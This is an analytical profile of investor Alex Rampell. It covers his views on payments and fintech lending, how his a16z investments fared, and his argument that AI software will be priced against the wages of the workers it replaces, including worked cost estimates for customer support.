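The threats discussed on the podcast included concentration, international standards, cryptocurrencies, Plaid, and merchants building their own network. Concentration is a risk because a few very large banks issue many of the cards, and any of them could demand better terms or leave.

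Rampell returned to the subject of merchants in *The Future of Payments Is…Red?* (Rampell 2023). Target's RedCard debit card takes money directly from the customer's bank account, so Target pays no interchange. Rampell calculated that if all of Target's $107.6 billion in 2022 sales had carried a 2% card fee, avoiding it would have added $2.2 billion to a pre-tax profit of $3.4 billion. But he noted that Target's own cards already accounted for 20% of sales, so it could still save at most about $1.7 billion, and less if some customers paid in cash.

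Target gives RedCard customers 5% off to save about 2%, which Rampell thought was a bad trade. He proposed that merchants instead pay customers once, perhaps $5, to switch from a card to a bank account. But a customer whose card pays 2% in rewards would lose $5 in rewards after spending $250. Rampell admitted that rewards were a "stubborn reason" the idea had not caught on.

Digital wallets looked like another threat to the card networks. a16z (2016) described a payment as a chain of pointers, in which the Uber app might point to PayPal, PayPal to an American Express card, and the card eventually to a bank account. A company that controlled one link could send the payment by a cheaper route. In 2021 Rampell described pay-later lending as a network that bypassed Visa and the banks. scuttleblurb found that neither had displaced the card networks, because wallets and lenders began issuing Visa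 and Mastercard cards so their customers could spend anywhere.

The Justice Department offered another explanation for Visa's position in 2024, when it sued the company as an illegal monopolist in debit payments. Chicago Booth's *Visa's Hidden Tax on Americans* reports the government's allegations that Visa's network carries more than 60% of US debit transactions and earns over $7 billion a year in fees from them. Two months later Sheedy (2024), in *Statement of Bill Sheedy*, told the Senate on Visa's behalf that payments were "dynamic and competitive". Visa's size does not settle the dispute, because the number of banks and merchants on its network would make it hard to replace even if it had done nothing wrong.

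### Choosing customers in lending and insurance

In the conversation *Fintech for Startups and Incumbents* (Rampell and Chen, 2019), Rampell described how startups could attack established financial companies. The conversation started from the fact that most businesses want as many customers as they can get, but lenders and insurers can lose money on each new one.

One way is to attract only the best customers. Safe drivers pay for the accidents of bad ones, and healthy people with life insurance subsidize unhealthy ones. Health IQ offered cheaper life insurance to people who could, for example, run a fast mile. The offer appealed to people who felt they were overpaying and put off those likely to cost the company money. A rival could take a fifth of an insurer's customers this way and leave the insurer with the unprofitable ones.

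Health IQ, another a16z investment, went bankrupt in 2023. By then it had moved into selling Medicare plans, so its failure is not a clear test of the idea.

Another way is to find new data. Rampell imagined a lender with 100 borrowers, half of whom will never repay. To break even, it has to charge the other half 100% interest. If a fraction *d* of borrowers repay nothing, the others must pay an interest rate of *d*/(1 − *d*), before any other costs. Under a 36% cap, the figure Rampell gave for Utah, a lender could not break even on one-year loans if more than about 26% of its borrowers defaulted.

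Better data lets a lender turn away more of the people who will default and charge the rest less. Branch, an a16z portfolio company that lent in countries without developed credit bureaus, used data from borrowers' phones to judge credit risk. Frank Chen, Rampell's colleague, said that people with a gambling app turned out to be more likely to repay, while people who ran down their batteries were less likely to. Branch started borrowers with tiny loans and lent them more each time they repaid.

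US law limits this approach because a harmless-looking fact can stand in for race or sex, as zip codes once did. Rampell acknowledged that history but thought some of the laws were outdated, since regulators can inspect a computer's code but could never inspect a loan officer's reasons. But he also said that the computer finds correlations nobody can explain, and regulators could not tell from the code whether one of those was standing in for race.

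### The investments and their results

a16z's *Alex Rampell* credits him with leading the firm's investments in Plaid, Mercury and Earnin, among dozens of others. This means that he was responsible for the deal within a16z, not necessarily that a16z was the main investor. SALT's *Alex Rampell*, from 2021, adds Quantopian and lists his board seats at the time.

| Company | Business | Rampell's role | Outcome |
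|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid | Connects apps to bank accounts | Led a16z's investment | Investors valued it at $6.1 billion in April 2025, down from $13.4 billion in 2021 |
| Mercury | Online accounts for startups | Led a16z's investment; board member | Investors valued it at $3.5 billion in March 2025 |
| Wise (formerly TransferWise) | International money transfers | Board member | Went public in London in July 2021 |
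| Quantopian | Tools for writing trading programs | Led a16z's investment; board member | Closed in late 2020 |
| PeerStreet | Sold investors stakes in property loans | Board member | Filed for bankruptcy in June 2023 |
| Earnin | Advances on wages | Led a16z's investment; board member | Washington, D.C., sued it in November 2024 |

Credit for the Wise investment should go more to a16z than to Rampell, because the firm had invested by January 2015, before he arrived. It is less clear whether he was on Plaid's board. He told SALT in 2021 that he was, but his biography from that year does not list the seat.

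Quantopian shut down its service, and some of its staff went to work at Robinhood. SALT's biography describes the company as "acquired by Robinhood", which makes the result sound better than it was. Quantopian had attracted plenty of amateur programmers, so distribution was not its main problem, but it could not turn enough of their programs into profitable investments.

PeerStreet failed after interest rates rose and hurt property lending. Rampell had described a related weakness to SALT two years earlier. JPMorgan could lend out more than $1 trillion of customers' deposits, he said, and no startup without a bank license could raise money as cheaply.

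Earnin has drawn the most attention from regulators. It advances workers wages they have earned before payday. In the 2019 conversation, Rampell presented it as a fairer alternative to payday lenders because it charged no interest or compulsory fee and tips were optional. The District of Columbia's attorney general alleged in the 2024 lawsuit that Earnin's tips and fees for fast transfers made the advances illegal high-interest loans.

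Rampell had argued in the same conversation that annual interest rates are misleading for very short loans. If someone borrows $9 and repays $10 four days later, the annual rate is about 1,000%, but the cost is only a dollar. That cost is reasonable for a single emergency, but a worker who takes a $100 advance every week and tips $3 each time pays $156 a year for the use of $100. For that worker, the annual rate of 156% is accurate.

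*Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) criticizes a16z's portfolio more broadly. It surveys 18 of the investments Johnston considered the firm's most notorious, including fintech companies he described as "implicated in fraud and illegality". The firm did not respond to his request for comment. Because he chose the companies for their notoriety, the survey cannot show how common such problems are among a16z's investments.

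Rampell was not responsible for every fintech company a16z backed. One of the firm's investments, Synapse, connected financial apps to banks and went bankrupt in 2024 with at least $65 million of customers' money missing. Neither a16z's biography of Rampell nor SALT's lists Synapse among his deals or board seats.

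## AI applications and the case for selling software against wages, 2024–2026

Rampell's job at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) widened from fintech to the Apps practice, which backs business and consumer software companies. He was leading it by October 2025, though it is unclear when he took over. In 2024 a16z raised $7.2 billion, including $1 billion for Apps. In January 2026 it announced another $15 billion, and 20VC's *a16z's $15BN Fundraise with Alex Rampell* (2026) put the new Apps fund at $1.7 billion. The two Apps funds add up to the $2.7 billion that a16z now gives for the practice.

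### The companies

In that interview, which a16z rebroadcast as *Alex Rampell on Venture at Scale and Founder Incentives* (The a16z Show, 2026), Rampell said his strategy is to look for software that customers can't easily leave, software that does an employee's job, and companies with data nobody else has.

Rampell sits on the board of Rillet, which sells accounting software that competes with NetSuite. Established companies rarely replace NetSuite because all their records are in it. "The best companies have hostages, not customers," Rampell said. Rillet therefore sells to new companies, which have nothing to replace. Rampell calls this approach "greenfield bingo." A startup picks a type of business software, builds a better version and waits for new customers to form. The approach works for accounting or payments software because new companies start all the time, but it would fail for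 hospital records software because hardly any new hospitals open.

Salient makes AI agents that phone people about their car loans. In *Why AI moats still matter (and how they've changed)*, a late 2025 conversation with Rampell, his colleague David Haber said the agents speak 50 languages, work around the clock and collect noticeably more than human callers do. He gave no figures for how much more they collect, and a16z is an investor in Salient.

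Eve, an a16z investment, sells software to lawyers who represent plaintiffs. Rampell often uses it as an example, though Haber sits on its board and the investment isn't clearly Rampell's own. These lawyers usually take a share of what they win instead of charging by the hour. A case that is certain to bring in $1,000 isn't worth a lawyer's time, but it becomes worth taking if software does most of the work. Rampell said a firm that had previously spent nothing on specialist software might pay $20,000 a year for Eve in place of an $80,000 employee it couldn't find.

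His example of unique data was vLex, which bought up Spanish court records, digitized them and sold access to law firms. By his account it took 25 years to reach a little over $20 million in annual revenue, then grew about fivefold after adding AI. A better general-purpose model would not threaten it much, since the model would still lack the records.

### The argument about wages

In *Input Coffee, Output Code*, Rampell (2024) argued that most business software had only turned filing cabinets into databases. Workday replaced the personnel files, Zendesk the customer support tickets and Salesforce the Rolodex. People still had to read the records and act on them, so accounting and personnel departments stayed the same size. Vendors used per-seat pricing, charging for each employee who used the software, so a customer with ten accountants would never buy more than about ten seats.

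AI software can itself act on the records. Intuit's QuickBooks could chase unpaid invoices as well as list them, and Workday could phone a job applicant's former employers. Rampell claims that customers will compare the price of such software with the wages of the person who would otherwise do the job. This extends his earlier argument about embedded finance. Restaurants spent too little on software to support a large company until Toast also processed their card payments, and he expects money from wage budgets to enlarge other small software markets in the same way.

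He also thought AI would suit work that comes in bursts. Low interest rates in 2021 created a sudden need for mortgage brokers, and that need ended when rates rose. Delta Air Lines probably needed tens of thousands of extra support staff after the CrowdStrike software failure in 2024. Companies can't train people that fast, and few people would train for a job that exists twice a year.

The figures he gives for the size of the opportunity vary:

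- In August 2024 he compared $300 billion a year of enterprise software spending with "many, many trillions" in white-collar wages.
- In December 2024, Rampell, Strange and Haber (2024), in *How AI is Transforming Labor Markets*, put the wages of US nurses at more than $600 billion a year and spending on software made for nurses at almost zero.
- By October 2025 he was comparing $300 billion of worldwide spending with a US labor market of $13 trillion, according to a summary of his talk, *Software is Eating Labor* (2025).

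The $300 billion is about right for software that companies rent over the internet, but the research firm Gartner puts worldwide spending on all software at more than $1 trillion. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 154 million jobs in May 2024, paying an average of about $68,000, or $10.5 trillion in total. That is in the same range as Rampell's $13 trillion, but it includes roofers and bus drivers, whose work office software will not do. The nurse figure looks high. About 3.3 million registered nurses earning an average of $98,000 would make $320 billion in total, so Rampell's number probably includes benefits and other nursing jobs.

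David George, another a16z partner, gave a better estimate of the wages at stake. He said on The a16z Show that US white-collar payroll is about 20% of GDP, which is roughly $6 trillion. Rampell is right that wages are much larger than software spending, but they are five or six times all software spending, while his own figures imply about forty times.

### A support department

Rampell's favorite example is a company that pays Zendesk $1.4 million a year. If AI answers every question, he says, the company needs no seats and Zendesk's revenue from it falls to zero. Sacra's *Zendesk Most Exposed to AI* lists Zendesk's main plans at $49 to $115 per support agent per month, so $1.4 million a year would cover about 1,000 agents on the most expensive of these plans.

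Suppose a company employs 1,000 agents at $45,000 each, the salary Rampell gives for an optometrist's receptionist, for a total payroll of $45 million. Sacra's *Sierra Aligns Pricing With Automation* estimates that a request costs $10 to $15 when a person handles it and $0.99 to $1.50 when AI does. At $12.50 per request, the midpoint of the range for a person, the payroll covers 3.6 million requests a year.

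AI won't resolve all of them. Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* reports that Fin, an AI agent from the support software company Intercom, resolves 68% of the 60,000 conversations that the budgeting app Rocket Money handles each month, at $0.99 apiece. At that rate and price, the department's annual costs would change as follows:

| | People only | AI resolves 68% |
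|---|---|---|
| Payroll | $45.0 million | $14.4 million |
| Zendesk seats | $1.4 million | $0.4 million |
| AI fees | – | $2.4 million |
| Total | $46.4 million | $17.3 million |

The real saving would be smaller, because the requests left for people are likely to be the hardest and someone has to supervise the AI. Spending on software would still double, from $1.4 million to about $2.9 million. If AI resolved every request at $0.99 to $1.50 each, Zendesk could charge $3.6 million to $5.4 million, or 2.6 to 3.9 times what it gets now. This fits Rampell's claim, in The a16z Show's *Atlassian CEO on the SaaS Apocalypse, AI Agents & What Comes Next* (2026), that Zendesk's revenue could "triple, quadruple" if it charged for results.

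But the AI company receives only about 8 cents for each dollar of payroll that the customer saves. George has a similar rule of thumb that customers get 90% of the value of a new technology and the companies that supply it get 10%. On that basis, software that did all US white-collar work would bring in about $600 billion a year, a tenth of the wages it replaced.

### Competition and the price of AI

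Rampell's other examples have much higher prices. He thinks an AI receptionist for an orthodontist could sell for $20,000 a year, which is 44% of a human receptionist's $45,000 salary. Eve's $20,000 is 25% of the wage it replaces. In customer support, where Intercom, Zendesk, Sierra and Decagon all sell similar products, AI costs roughly 7 to 15% as much as a person. Competition would produce this pattern, and orthodontists may expect to pay less too once more companies offer AI receptionists.

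Customer support vendors have room to cut prices further. Activant Capital cites a projection by the investment bank William Blair that AI software companies will have gross margins of 60 to 70%, compared with 80% for older online software. At those margins, a resolution priced at $0.99 would cost the vendor 30 to 40 cents.

Rampell accepts much of this. He told Haber that if 20 companies of the same size sell the same thing, prices "converge on the price of electricity". He had seen this happen at TrialPay, which by his account had about 20 competitors, all using their investors' money to sell at a loss. He expects most such companies to go bankrupt or merge, after which the largest can offer a better product and charge more for it.

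A company can also make it hard for customers to leave. Rampell asked Salient's founder what would happen if a rival offered the same phone calls at half the price. The founder replied that the calls were only a way in, and that Salient would build the software where lenders keep their loan records. Rampell says the company has since done so. If that works, holding customers' data will protect Salient in the long term, as it does NetSuite, and selling against wages will mainly have helped it grow quickly at the start.

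Another of Rampell's rules makes high prices harder to defend. He argues that companies rarely switch payroll providers because the fee is tiny compared with the payroll, whereas a supplier that takes most of a customer's profit gives the customer a strong reason to switch. An optometrist would notice a $20,000 charge for an AI receptionist much more than the $500 they now spend on software. Haber responds that a customer who has let a whole team go depends on the software that replaced it, but he admitted it was an open question whether switching to another product would be harder than rehiring the team.

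### Incumbents and lost seats

Rampell acknowledges that his distribution-and-innovation rule favors established companies in AI. Retailers dismissed the internet in 1996 and phone makers dismissed the iPhone in 2007, which gave startups time, but he can't find a chief executive who thinks AI is a bad idea. By late 2025 he expected most incumbents to do well.

The exceptions depend on what a seat is for. Zendesk's seats belong to people whose work AI can do. Workday charges for every employee of a company, most of whom do not use it to produce anything, so AI removes the reason for the charge only if the company employs fewer people. Adobe is in between, since a company may need fewer designers but will still need some. Rampell complained in the Atlassian conversation that investors could not tell these cases apart. Software shares had fallen sharply in February 2026, and Fortune reported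 that Workday had lost $40 billion in value.

Intercom's results show how closely revenue can follow seats. Sacra's *From Seats to Per-Resolution Pricing* says Intercom's growth slowed to 10% in 2023 as customers' support teams shrank. Intercom had barely begun selling its own AI, Fin, so Fin was probably not the cause. Growth then recovered, and Sacra estimates revenue of $343 million in 2024, when Intercom was charging for both seats and resolutions.

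Zendesk is making the same change. Its chief executive said in an interview on Dailymotion that it would end the year with about $200 million in annual recurring revenue from AI, up from nothing two years earlier. Sacra estimates that Zendesk's total revenue was $1.58 billion before it went private, so AI is already a substantial addition, though it is unclear how many seats Zendesk has lost. Rampell said in his 2025 talk that Zendesk was already testing pricing based on results in New Zealand, according to the summary in *Software is Eating Labor*. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports that Zendesk charges for AI only when the software resolves a request, which is the kind of pricing Rampell recommends, and that it presents its AI agents as "a unit of labor", much as he would.

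Built In reports that the new pricing made Intercom's customers anxious because they couldn't predict their bills, even when Fin was working well. A per-seat bill is the same every month, but under the new pricing, a product launch can sharply increase the number of requests, and the bill rises with it.

Rampell called "preposterous" the prediction that companies will stop buying software altogether and have AI write their own. Workday, for example, has to handle maternity leave in Indiana and many other special cases that its developers learned about over the years. Spending data support him so far. In *Why AI Isn't Killing SaaS Yet* (Farley, Wiethe and Kharazian, 2026), the lead economist at the payments company Ramp says many older software companies may be more resilient than people expect.

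That leaves startups with the markets that have no strong incumbent. Rampell doubts that OpenAI will build software for orthodontists while it has larger opportunities. He learned this reasoning from Dan Rose, a Facebook executive who turned down one of TrialPay's proposals. Rose agreed that Rampell was offering him a gold brick, but said it was a hundred feet away and Facebook had hundreds more at its feet.

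### Founders and the 2026 talks

In January 2026 Rampell told the technology talk show TBPN that many of the best founders are driven by "revenge or redemption", according to a16z's *Alex Rampell on TBPN* (2026). He explained the idea more fully to 20VC, using his favorite novel, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, whose hero becomes rich but cares only about punishing the people who had him imprisoned. Dave Duffield founded Workday after a hostile takeover of PeopleSoft, his previous company. Renaud Laplanche founded LendingClub, lost his job there, and started a competitor, Upgrade.

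These are all successes, and Rampell did not say how many resentful founders fail. He was frank that the trait matters to a16z because a $100 million sale is too small to make a difference to a fund that large, though a young founder would normally be foolish to refuse the offer. A founder who wants revenge will keep going, which suits the investor whether or not it is better for the founder.

He also looks for people who can "materialize labor, capital and customers" by persuading colleagues to take a pay cut, investors to put in money and a first customer to trust a company that may soon run out of cash. He warned founders against raising money at too high a price, and said he had made this mistake at TrialPay. Google offered to buy the company at about the valuation of its last funding round, but the deal fell through, and new investors then balked at the price. He recalled that TrialPay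 once laid off about 70% of its staff.

In his other 2026 talks, Rampell applied his ideas to particular markets. In "Why AI Could Turn Small Law Firms Into Billion-Dollar Businesses", he spoke with Jay Madheswaran, a founder of Eve. A few months earlier, Haber had argued that a plaintiffs' firm that becomes five times as efficient can take on five times as many clients, whereas a firm that bills by the hour loses income when it works faster. That growth depends on there being enough good cases. If every firm buys the same software, firms may have to compete for clients by taking a smaller share of the winnings.

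"Why a $1M Startup Wasn't Worth Building in the Age of AI", with the entrepreneur Jean-Denis Greze, and "The $100B Niches Hiding Inside Payments" are about markets that investors might overlook. Rampell and Terry Angelos, his co-founder at TrialPay, also discussed agentic commerce, in which AI agents shop and pay on people's behalf. TrialPay relied on catching a shopper's attention at the checkout, which would be harder if the shopper were an AI agent.

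### Jobs and regulation

Rampell mainly argues that people will use AI for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. He does not expect it to eliminate most jobs. Many people who use Uber would never have taken a taxi, because finding one was too much trouble. JPMorgan can't afford to give every customer a personal human adviser, but it could give them all AI advisers.

He is less optimistic about particular occupations. When 20VC's host, Harry Stebbings, pressed him about customer support, Rampell agreed that its labor market "might get decimated". He thought airlines and law firms could move some of the people into work that depends on personal relationships, such as looking after their best customers. AI does the work of 680 of the 1,000 agents in the support department above. A company that found new jobs for all 680 would save nothing on payroll, so the large savings that make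 AI easy to sell depend on most of them leaving.

In a conversation with Rampell, Mike Cannon-Brookes, the chief executive of the software company Atlassian, distinguished between work that is limited in volume and work that isn't. Customers ask a limited number of support questions, so a company that answers them faster needs fewer people. Software development and marketing have no such limit, so a company may prefer to get more done with the same staff.

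Rampell has criticized Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, for "trying to eliminate AI", but did not cite any proposal by Khanna that would do this. In the 20VC interview he also said he would rather have two brilliant engineers at the Internal Revenue Service than 80,000 employees, to illustrate his view that governments too often try to solve problems by spending more.

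Rampell mostly presents regulation of AI products as a reason to buy them. The law restricts what debt collectors may say, and he argues that a lender can be more certain of an AI agent's compliance than a person's. This is plausible for a fixed script, but an agent that answers freely can also say something it shouldn't, and it may repeat the mistake on thousands of calls before anyone notices.

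Rampell does not discuss AI safety in his 2024 essay or in his long conversations with Haber and Stebbings. Andreessen Horowitz has lobbied on AI policy, but the firm's positions are not evidence of his own views.
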